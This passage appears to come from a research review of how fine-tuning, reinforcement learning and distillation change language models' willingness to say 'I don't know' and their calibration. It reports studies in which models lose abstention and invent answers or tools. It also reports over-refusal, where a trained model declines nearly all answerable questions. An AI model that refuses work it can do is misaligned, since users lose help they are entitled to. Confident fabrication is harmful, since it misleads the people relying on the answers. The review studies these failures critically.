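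One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (Pope Francis's). The original Llama model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After full fine-tuning on the unrelated fictitious contracts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. The version fine-tuned with LoRA named Ringo Starr.

Experience replay tries to preserve abstention by mixing the new facts with questions the original model declined. It worked fairly well but unevenly. R-Tuning stayed below 20%, but the version tested expresses doubt after giving an answer, which the judges may not have counted as declining.

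SEAT, their own method, needs no examples of refusals. It freezes a random 80% of the weights. It also makes a copy of each training question with the subject's name replaced by a random invented one, and penalizes the tuned model for responding to the copy differently from the original model:

loss = loss on the new facts + KL(original model ‖ tuned model) on the renamed questions

The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It keeps the model from inventing an address for a company it has never seen while the model learns the delivery address in one company's contract. After Llama was trained on the contracts, freezing alone preserved 81% abstention, the renamed questions alone preserved 63%, and both together preserved 95%.

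Shen and colleagues justify the freezing by proving that, under mild assumptions, average abstention on unknown questions can't change much unless the model's final activations on those questions also move. They also prove that updating fewer weights puts a tighter limit on this movement. However, this second proof compares sparse and full updates at the same learning rate. The sparse runs used two or three times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so the case for SEAT rests mainly on the experimental results.

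They also plotted the models' final-layer activations along the directions in which the 187 invented questions vary most. In the original model, questions about well-known facts were clearly separated from questions about fictitious companies and authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, questions about the fictitious authors, which the model had never seen, were mixed in with those about well-known facts. LoRA also reduced the separation, while SEAT largely preserved it.

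These plots match the models' behavior, but they show only a few directions. The models might still encode the difference elsewhere without acting on it. Research on recovering honesty in fine-tuned models investigates this possibility.

SEAT's results provide little evidence about over-refusal. The tuned models correctly answered 99% of a separate set of questions about well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, so they hadn't begun to decline everything. But such easy questions don't test whether the models decline harder ones they could answer.

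SEAT is also designed to preserve the old policy rather than fit a new one. This makes sense when the new data are isolated facts, since learning one company's address doesn't help the model know another's. If training improved the model across a whole subject, the same penalty could keep it declining questions it had become able to answer.

### Confidence can get worse even when accuracy doesn't

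In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning affects confidence rather than abstention. They sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, into known and unknown by sampling Llama3-8B's answers. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known.

Calibration worsened as the share of known questions grew. Even replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it noticeably worse. The same pattern held on other datasets and in models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families.

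During training on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% for both right and wrong answers. During training on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, AUROC was 0.77 with known questions and 0.85 with unknown ones. Training on known questions therefore also made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so rescaling the scores wouldn't be enough.

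The likely reason is that once a model gets a question right, it can only reduce its loss further by becoming more confident. Training only on questions the model already knows also pushes it to treat its first guess as always right, which it won't be on the test questions.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shen and colleagues, whose models learned entirely new facts and stopped abstaining. But the two groups measured different things, and in theory SFT can keep a model's confidence calibrated while training it to answer every question. That could explain the difference, but it is an inference, because neither group measured both confidence and abstention.

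Removing known questions from the training set does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on OpenBookQA. Their method, CogCalib, keeps all the questions but discourages high confidence on the known ones. It counts a question as known if the model's loss on the right answer is below a cut-off, which it refits during training because the model keeps changing.

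Wang and colleagues report that CogCalib cut Llama3-8B's expected calibration error by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, one variant reduced the error from 0.112 to 0.025, while adjusting a single temperature after training reduced it only to 0.099. CogCalib didn't lower accuracy, but discouraging high confidence on all questions did, so it mattered that the method tracked what the model currently knew.

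Instruction tuning can also make models overconfident in languages that are absent from the tuning data. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small models on instruction data in high-resource languages (those with plenty of available text) and tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

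Averaged over all the languages in one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose only from 43.1% to 43.9% after tuning, but its calibration error tripled, from 0.023 to 0.071. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, and its calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.317. On a harder benchmark, Gemma's accuracy nearly doubled, and Mistral 7B's calibration improved slightly, so tuning does not always bring small accuracy gains and worse calibration.

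Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the right answer, brought Gemma's calibration error back down to 0.044 with almost no loss of accuracy. It worked across languages even though it used no data in the low-resource ones.

Huang and colleagues didn't test abstention, but their results suggest that a confidence cut-off set using English questions would let through too many wrong answers in languages such as Yoruba.

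### What decides the direction

The best-tested factor is the share of refusal examples in the new data. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) varied it directly while teaching Llama 3.1 8B 150 new facts. As the share rose from 10% to 50%, abstention increased by nearly 53% and accuracy on general questions fell by 6.2%. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found that abstention collapsed or nearly collapsed when every example contained an answer.

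A model that declines more questions isn't necessarily better at choosing which ones to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark, tested models that answer using retrieved documents. Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, declined 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, while every configuration outside the Trust-Align family attempted at least 78.7%. Overall, *DeclineCraft* found that fine-tuning moves models along the existing trade-off between declining the questions they should decline and attempting the answerable ones, without improving that trade-off.

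The order of training may also matter, although the evidence involves safety refusals. Son and colleagues taught models to decline both unknown and harmful questions, varying the order. When they taught abstention first, it survived the later safety training and the models kept their knowledge. Models trained in the reverse order gave noticeably fewer correct answers. This is consistent with the collapse that Shen and colleagues found, because the later training here also contained refusals.

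Experiments have tested how a model's prior knowledge of the fine-tuning data affects its confidence, but the effect on abstention is inferred. Shen and colleagues used only new facts, so they could not compare them with known ones. Training on known questions might also damage an abstention policy if the policy relies on confidence and the training inflates it. A policy that depends on the type of question might hardly be affected. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* doesn't settle this either, because it varied the share of refusals but always used new facts.

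The effect of refreshing the labels during training is the least tested. *KARL* plausibly criticises supervised abstention training for its static labels, but CRaFT drops labels that seem likely to go out of date rather than updating them. CogCalib updates its estimate of what the model knows during training, but uses it to control confidence rather than to teach abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstention back to individual training examples, describes how training data change abstention during realistic SFT as underexplored. None of these experiments relabelled the questions partway through training and compared the result with fixed labels while keeping the share of refusals the same, which would test the effect directly.

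## Experiments on reinforcement learning and reasoning training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only correct answers, so in theory it should make models abstain less. This is hard to test on reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, because developers often train them with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

The largest comparison is *AbstentionBench*, which tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, or leave out essential information. For three math and science datasets, the researchers removed everything before the final question from ordinary problems. One problem became "How many bolts in total does it take?" A reasoning model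 called s1.1 treated this as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply was an abstention, and asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise counted as one. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time, but the labelled replies came from two non-reasoning models.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
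|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (made from it) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (made from it) | 80% | 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT / DPO / RLVR | 65% / 74% / 75% | 43% / 53% / 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B after SFT / DPO / RLVR | 70% / 79% / 79% | 57% / 67% / 66% |

The often-quoted 24% drop in abstention after reasoning training is a drop of 24 percentage points, averaged over the first two comparisons in the table. Abstention fell by about 35% relative to the two models' starting levels. It also fell on math and science questions, which reasoning training focuses on.

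However, the developers made both of these reasoning models by fine-tuning instruction-tuned models on reasoning traces generated by another model, without adding reinforcement learning. The 24-point drop is therefore evidence about supervised training.

The Tülu 3 models are better evidence on RLVR because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The RLVR stage, which used math problems and instructions that a program can check, lowered abstention by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one. *AbstentionBench* describes this as a surprising degradation, but such small changes in a single run, scored by an imperfect judge, could easily be noise. However, RLVR hardly changed accuracy either, so this stage may have involved too little training to show what heavier training does.

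OpenAI's o1, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. The two models also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a model can still abstain about as often as ordinary models after extensive reinforcement learning.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

The researchers tested whether longer reasoning makes abstention worse by cutting off s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. Accuracy rose with the token limit, but abstention did not improve on one set of word problems and fell on another. The DeepSeek model showed a similar trend on harder science and math questions, but on the word problems it often stopped reasoning before reaching the 512-token limit.

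On graduate-level science questions with the context removed, o1 abstained on 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two math sets, effort made almost no difference to how often it abstained.

The reasoning models' output often identified missing information. On a problem about a sliding ladder, s1.1 wrote that it didn't know the ladder's length, tried several lengths, and then chose one of the multiple-choice options. When the judge evaluated the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstention on unanswerable questions, but also on answerable ones, partly because s1.1's training encourages it to keep questioning its own work. Doubt in the reasoning is therefore an imperfect indicator of when a model should abstain.

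The test may have encouraged s1.1 to commit to an answer. After the reasoning ended, the researchers' code added the words "Final Answer:", which are more likely to elicit a number than "I don't know". This could explain some of the 24-point drop.

Some of the lost abstention returned when a system prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if there was too little evidence and to ask for clarification if a question was unclear. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more on unanswerable questions, with little increase in needless abstention. So the models could still recognize some of these questions when told to look for them. But *AbstentionBench* treats the prompt as a practical aid that probably doesn't fix the underlying problem.

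### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the reinforcement learning themselves in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, so they could compare each model before and after training. They used the PPO algorithm to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems. A right answer earned 1 point and anything else earned nothing. They also added an instruction to every problem telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

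They then measured refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 math word problems, the factual questions from SelfAware, and 246 altered competition problems. Refusals fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% of them after training.

These figures count only replies that give "I don't know" in the exact format requested. A reply that explained why a problem couldn't be solved, but didn't use the phrase, would count as failing to refuse. The models' abstention rate also had fairly little room to fall, since 30% is already low for questions with no answer.

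Even so, the fall is far larger than in the Tülu models. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a theory that may explain why. They studied GRPO, an algorithm that samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model abstains with probability a, and its answers are right with probability p, their formula implies that an accuracy-only reward pushes it towards answering with an expected strength of

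(n − 1) × a(1 − a) × p

where n is the number of replies in the group. The push depends on the model producing both answers and abstentions. With groups of eight, it is 1.12p if the model abstains 20% of the time, but only 0.07p if it abstains 1% of the time.

Shi and colleagues invited "I don't know" on every problem, which probably made their models abstain more during training and so gave the reward abstentions to suppress. In ordinary RLVR on solvable math, models may rarely abstain, leaving few abstentions to penalize. This is only a possible explanation, since the two studies also used different algorithms and differ in other ways.

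Accuracy-only rewards do little to discourage abstention on questions a model almost never gets right. But Bottman and Oblomkov show that an update on one question also shifts the model's choice between answering and abstaining on other questions, to the extent that the questions' gradients point the same way. Training on solvable problems could therefore make a model answer unsolvable ones, even if the training data contains none.

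### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

Shi and colleagues prevented the loss by replacing some of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. They created these problems, called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), by using OpenAI's o3-mini to alter real competition problems, for example by deleting a key number or adding an impossible condition.

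Replacing 1% of the problems had little effect. At 10%, three of the four models refused most unanswerable questions:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning | Without SUM | With 10% SUM |
|---|---|---|
| Refused: unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refused: unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Refused: altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Correct: GSM8K (grade-school math) | 90% | 85% |
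| Correct: MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Correct: Olympiad problems | 25% | 23% |
| Correct: Minerva (undergraduate math) | 23% | 19% |
| Correct: AMC 2023 (competition math) | 57% | 50% |

This did more than restore the old policy, since the model had originally refused only 30% of the word problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across the five answerable tests. If a correct refusal is worth as much as a correct answer, and the word problems are typical of unanswerable questions, the change is a net gain once about one question in twenty is unanswerable.

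The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still refused only 4% of the word problems with 10% SUM. With 30%, its average refusal rate across the three sets rose to about 90%, with little loss of accuracy. Using 50% reduced accuracy more, with the average falling from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of that drop in accuracy may be due to over-refusal. The accuracy scores count a refusal and a wrong answer alike, so they don't show whether the models had lost skill or were declining problems they could solve. The researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations to the training problems and judged only 87% of them correct. If some of the incorrectly altered problems were still solvable, the reward trained the model to refuse them needlessly.

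After training only on math, the models refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues interpret this striking result as a sign that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all five tests with answerable questions were math tests, so a model that had begun to decline nearly every factual question would have scored just as well.

### Calls to tools that aren't there

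A loss of abstention can also affect how models use tools, such as a calculator or a weather service. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), highlighted in Ravikumar's review, tested models on requests that required a particular tool, which was withheld. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant one in the other. In both, the right response was to admit that it couldn't help.

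Before further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented or misused a tool in 35% of cases where it had no tools and 55% of cases where it had an irrelevant one. Yin and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on GSM8K, which involves no tools. Both rates rose steadily as its math improved.

Ravikumar argues that this training teaches a general policy of always answering, which carries over to situations where the model should decline. Yin and colleagues place more emphasis on the reasoning itself. They trained two versions of the same model to use tools, with the same data and rewards, but required only one to reason first.

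| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Invented or misused a tool (none available / irrelevant one) | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% / 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% / 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% / 100% | 0.45 |

The difference is large, but the model that reasoned first also improved far more at using tools, with its score rising by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other model. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of more successful training. Comparing checkpoints with equal scores would be more informative.

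Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given reduced the rate at which it did so only from 90.2% to 87.5%, so prompting helped much less than it did in *AbstentionBench*. Training it with DPO to prefer honest replies reduced the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered its score on ordinary tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. After DPO, the model was still better at using tools than the original model, but also more likely to invent them.

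### Newer reasoning models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six pairs of models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1. The questions came from *AbstentionBench* and a set of math problems, each missing one value. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was.

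The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering. This supports the older finding, but the main statistical test compared the gap between answering and abstaining, which would widen even if reasoning training improved only the answers. The pairs also differ in whatever else their developers changed, so comparing them can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

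Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for where the models first mentioned missing information in their reasoning, which was usually within the first quarter. The models kept reasoning after that, and their reasoning was at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

Some models let users turn reasoning on and off without changing the weights, so the effect of reasoning can be measured separately from the effect of training. *DeclineCraft* tested 13 of them on questions with retrieved documents. Reasoning raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained about 15% of the time with reasoning and 7.7% without it, while most other reasoning models declined about as often as their counterparts without reasoning. Yin and colleagues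 found that Qwen3 8B misused an irrelevant tool 57% of the time with reasoning and 36% without it.

Inference-time reasoning therefore has no consistent effect on abstention. Even within the Qwen3 family, it made models more cautious in one test and less cautious in another.

### Hard questions that do have answers

The Hallucination Tax experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model stop declining questions it should decline. But it tests refusal only on unanswerable questions, so it can't show whether a model that gets better at hard, solvable problems starts answering the ones it can now solve.

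Confidence scores give some indirect evidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition math and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but not enough to justify the extra confidence, and a calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

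This would matter for a policy that declines any answer with a confidence score below a fixed cut-off. The variance of the scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and their average was 0.98, so at most about one score in seven can be below 0.9. A cut-off of 0.9 would accept most answers, including many wrong ones. A higher cut-off would help only if the scores still ranked correct answers above wrong ones, and a policy trained into the model might not depend on these scores at all.

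Bottman and Oblomkov tested abstention on solvable problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which got about 70% of its grade-school math problems right, with a higher reward for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, and varied the difference. Their theory puts the tipping point where the reward for abstaining equals the expected reward for answering an average problem, which for this model is about 70% of the reward for a right answer. Every run with an abstention reward above that point ended with the model declining at least 80% of the test problems, and no run below it did. Given the model's earlier accuracy, many of the declined problems must have been ones it could solve. Declining them was over-refusal only where the model's chance of being right was high enough for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining, which is not the case for an average problem above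 the tipping point.

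## Experiments on distillation

A teacher model's "I don't know" replies indicate which questions it can't answer reliably. A student trained on the teacher's replies may learn to abstain on the same questions, but it can usually answer fewer questions reliably, so the teacher's pattern of abstention doesn't match the student's ability.

If the student copies the teacher's choices exactly, it may answer many questions that it usually gets wrong. This is under-refusal, as in the earlier example of the weakened copy. (Copying could also cause over-refusal. A student with extra training in medicine might decline medical questions just because its teacher did.)

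*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) similarly argues that a student may match its teacher in most cases but not near the capability boundary, and may keep the teacher's style of answering without its uncertainty. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, and few experiments test it directly. Most experiments measure the student's confidence, or its refusals on questions that nobody could answer.

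### How much of the teacher's doubt gets through

Cross-entropy loss trains a model to match its training data, so a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities learns the teacher's uncertainty along with its answers. If the student is trained only on the teacher's top choice, it learns to put all its probability on that answer.

Training on replies sampled from the teacher falls in between. With many samples per question, the training data would contain the teacher's different answers in the right proportions, but with one reply per question it contains only one of them. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that students trained on single replies underestimate the teacher's uncertainty and vary their own answers too little. Averaging over several replies helps, and the noise shrinks in proportion to their number.

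Even a student trained on all of the teacher's probabilities can become overconfident. It may put most of its probability on a wrong answer to a new question, because it has learned the teacher's usual level of confidence without the knowledge that supports it.

A stronger teacher may make this worse. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), teachers and students ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and the students trained on the teachers' full next-token probabilities. As the teacher improved, the student's probabilities moved further from the teacher's, and eventually a better teacher produced a worse student. The paper demonstrated this effect, called the capacity gap, for text prediction and not for abstention. If abstention behaves similarly, the strongest available model may not be the best source of "I don't know" labels for a small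 student.

### Confidence without the knowledge behind it

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, compared confidence with accuracy in a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its students, which were classifiers with 86 million parameters each. The comparison used AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options each, so guessing would get 20% right.

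The ordinary student learned from the teacher's output probabilities. In the paper's own method, PROBE-KD, a probe learned to predict the right answer from the teacher's activations, and a student then learned from the probe's probabilities. The paper argues that the activations contain information that the teacher loses or distorts when it turns them into an answer.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
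|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 30 |
| Ordinary student | 48% | 26.6% | 21 |
| Probe on the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% | 2 |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 |

The ordinary student is badly overconfident, but less so than the teacher was. The effect of distillation is easier to see with the probe, whose confidence almost matched its accuracy. The student distilled from it was overconfident by 6 points, because accuracy fell by 21 points from probe to student while confidence fell by only about 16.

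PROBE-KD still left the student much better calibrated than ordinary distillation did. It added almost no knowledge, since a student trained only on the correct answers got 29.3% right. Fine-tuning the teacher to 52.3% accuracy didn't help much either, raising the accuracy of a student trained by ordinary distillation only from 26.6% to 27.8%.

These students could not abstain, so the effect on abstention depends on how someone uses their confidence. A cut-off at 50% should reject most answers from a model that is right about a quarter of the time, but the ordinary student's average confidence is already close to 50%. A cut-off is also useful only if a student is more confident when it is right, and the averages don't show whether either student was.

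### A teacher that has seen the solution

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied on-policy distillation when the teacher has information that the student never gets. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. Some versions use the same model in both roles but give the teacher extra information, such as a worked solution, an expert demonstration or feedback from an automatic check.

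Zhang and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence after each answer. A teacher that is given the solution will state a confidence close to 100%. Since the student is trained on every token, including the stated confidence, it learns to state the same confidence without being given the solution.

They prove three results about this, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose the student gets a question right 40% of the time, and the extra information reveals whether each attempt is right. The teacher's confidence should then be 100% for the correct attempts and 0% for the rest. The student can't reproduce this from the question alone, so its best estimate is the average, 40%, which is also its true success rate.

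The teacher's extra information biases the student only because developers choose information that helps the teacher succeed. If a teacher given a worked solution gets the question right 95% of the time, the student learns to state 95% confidence while still being right only 40% of the time.

Useful extra information makes the teacher's answers less varied on average, so imitating the teacher pushes the student towards less varied answers too. This could make confidence scores based on agreement between samples less reliable, even if nobody asks the model to state its confidence.

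These proofs describe what the training aims at, but not how overconfident the student was beforehand or how far the training moves it. To measure both, Zhang and colleagues tested two methods: SDFT, in which the teacher sees demonstrations, and SDPO, in which it sees feedback.

| Before / after SDFT / after SDPO | Average stated confidence (%) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
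| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7 / 97.2 / 93.5 | 58.7 / 48.1 / 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 / 99.6 / 97.3 | 32.4 / 32.0 / 31.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science questions | 83.1 / 88.2 / 94.9 | 49.3 / 43.0 / 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 91.1 / 98.1 / 98.5 | 36.7 / 30.5 / 30.5 |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed each time. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation made overconfidence worse, which their own figures contradict. Distillation mostly failed to remove existing overconfidence.

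The effect on ranking may matter more for abstention. The ranking score is how often a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as failures. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this score fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT. The model claimed nearly 100% confidence almost every time, so most comparisons were ties and no confidence cut-off could do much to separate right answers from wrong ones. After SDFT, the score also fell for Olmo on science questions but rose in the other two cases.

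Their remedy, CaOPD, replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate:

1. The student attempts each training question several times, and an automatic check finds the share of attempts that are right. Eight attempts were enough.
2. The method writes this share over the confidence the student stated, and over the confidence in the extra material the teacher sees.
3. Distillation continues as before. A student that got three of eight attempts right learns to state about 38%.

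Adding CaOPD to SDFT reduced expected calibration error in all four cases. For Olmo on science questions, the error fell from 0.429 to 0.176 and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Accuracy rose in the other three cases.

One headline result is weaker than it looks. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 32 points to −0.7, but expected calibration error was still 0.228. The model was overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, so the errors cancelled out in the average.

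In another experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on tool use and then on chemistry, which is similar to the further training this report covers. On chemistry questions, expected calibration error was 0.513 with SDFT alone and 0.126 with CaOPD. Without the chemistry training, CaOPD's calibration error on these questions was 0.358, so the calibration it learned from tool use carried over only partly.

CaOPD takes its targets from the current student, so they change as the student improves. This makes them less likely to go out of date during training than the fixed "I don't know" labels used in most abstention training. But the method teaches the student to state its confidence rather than to abstain, so a developer would still have to turn that confidence into a decision to answer or decline.

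### Counting lost refusals

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) looked directly at refusals in four small distilled models, using questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question offers two people and "unknown" as possible answers. In half of the questions (12,148), the context gives no basis for choosing a person, so "unknown" is always right. The other half give enough context to answer. The test therefore measures whether a model declines when the question lacks information, not when the model lacks knowledge.

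Each student trained on its teacher's replies to 51,760 general instructions. As a control, Rath fine-tuned the same student on the same instructions with replies from the Alpaca dataset. The paper describes these replies as human-written, but they originally came from an OpenAI model. The control is therefore arguably distillation from a different teacher, which might make the difference between the distilled student and the control look smaller than it is.

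Rath also measured how much refusals vary when the model hasn't changed. Each undistilled model answered every question five times, with a little randomness in its choices. In the least stable model, 27% of the refusals in one run became stereotyped answers in another. Someone comparing one run before distillation with one run after it could easily have mistaken this variation for damage from distillation.

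The last two columns below show the share of original refusals that became stereotyped answers after training, minus this noise floor. Negative numbers mean the trained model kept more of these refusals than another run of the original model did.

| Student | Refusals before training | Noise floor | Fine-tuned (points above floor) | Distilled (points above floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
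| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 83% | 0.4% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 5% | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 19% | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 15.7 |

Gemma and Phi gave reliable refusals, and both lost more of them through distillation than through fine-tuning. The difference was 1.6 to 2.8 points across three matched pairs of training runs for Gemma, and about 2 points in a single pair for Phi. SmolLM2 showed a similar difference, but it refused so rarely that it had few refusals to lose. OLMo's refusals were too unstable to support a conclusion.

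These figures count only stereotyped answers, but naming either person is a mistake when the context doesn't identify one. If we count both kinds of answer, distillation turned 10 to 15% of Gemma's original refusals into answers, and fine-tuning turned 6 to 10%. Gemma's overall refusal rate barely moved because the model began to decline other questions, so comparing only the total number of refusals would have missed most of the change.

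When a distilled student gave a new stereotyped answer, the teacher had usually declined the same question. The student had therefore not learned an abstention policy that would have helped it, which is a different problem from copying a more knowledgeable teacher's abstention boundary. It probably did not learn the policy because the teacher's replies to the general instructions contained almost no refusals.

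### Adding refusals to the training data

An obvious fix is to add some refusals, which Rath tried on SmolLM2 1.7B using bias questions from categories kept out of the main test. The model then answered 2,376 answerable school science questions, with and without an extra "Cannot be determined" option.

| SmolLM2 1.7B | Accuracy without the option | Chose the option when offered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 14% |
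| Fine-tuned, no refusals added | 76% | 3% |
| Distilled from Mistral 7B, no refusals added | 79% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned, 1% refusals | 77% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned, 7% refusals | 75% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned, 5% matched pairs | 75% | 36% |
| Distilled, 5% matched pairs | 34% | 99% |

The model trained with 7% refusals showed extreme over-refusal. It could still answer three-quarters of the questions, but it declined nearly all of them when it was allowed to abstain. Rath concludes that it had learned to abstain whenever that option was available, a pattern similar to the "abstention inflation" that Ling and colleagues found in other models.

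Each matched pair contained a question with too little context, answered "unknown", and a version with enough context, answered correctly. This pairing should have prevented overuse of "unknown", but the fine-tuned model still chose it more than twice as often as the original model. The distilled version chose it almost every time and had also lost much of its ability to answer.

Using fewer refusals helped only partly. When matched pairs made up 0.1 to 0.5% of the data, the model kept more of its original refusals than resampling would, but its accuracy on bias questions with enough context was 2.5 to 4 points below the control's. At 0.5%, it also chose the abstention option on 39% of a harder set of science questions, compared with 7% for the original model.

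Varying the format of the examples avoided the collapse but preserved none of the original refusals. Another approach penalized the student for departing from the original model on a separate set of questions. This preserved the pattern of refusals best, without the student choosing the abstention option too often. SEAT uses a similar penalty to protect abstention during fine-tuning.

These results may not carry over to a chatbot that must write its own "I don't know". When Rath removed the answer options and let the distilled models answer freely, they refused at most 5.5% of the questions, though they often hedged by mentioning both people. They were no more likely to give a stereotyped answer to questions on which they had lost a multiple-choice refusal than to other questions. Both the lost refusals and the collapse may therefore depend more on how a model treats a listed option than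 on whether it recognizes missing information.

### Too few refusals on one subject, too many on another

Distilled models can also abstain too often in some cases and too rarely in others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all smaller than the model from the same family that abstained less on *AbstentionBench*.

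One test used news questions from August to December 2025, after every model's training data ended. The distilled models declined to answer 8.15% of these on average, compared with 24.52% for the instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models got only about 5% of the questions right, so even they should have declined far more often.

In another test, models judged whether everyday actions were "wrong" or "not wrong", such as telling a scared little brother that the dentist would hurt. The distilled models declined to answer 32% of the time on average, compared with 0.52% for the instruction-tuned models. The distilled models declined more often at every size, with individual rates between 16% and 50%.

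A single cut-off could not correct both errors. But the ethics result is weak evidence about abstention, because declining to judge someone's behavior may be closer to safety refusal, and some of the "refusals" may be replies in the wrong format. One model in the same study, a small version of s1.1, declined every ethics question when given no examples and none when given five.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. DeepSeek made these four models from base models, not from the instruction-tuned ones used for comparison, so the distilled models may never have had the abstention policy they appear to have lost. The average for the instruction-tuned models includes a fifth model with no distilled counterpart.

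The s1.1 models, which Kini and colleagues classify as fine-tuned rather than distilled, also learned from another model's reasoning, but they became more likely to decline news questions. They declined 77% of the late-2025 questions, but also 74% of questions from 2023, which their training data could have covered. Learning from another model's reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make a student more or less willing to answer.

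### Agents

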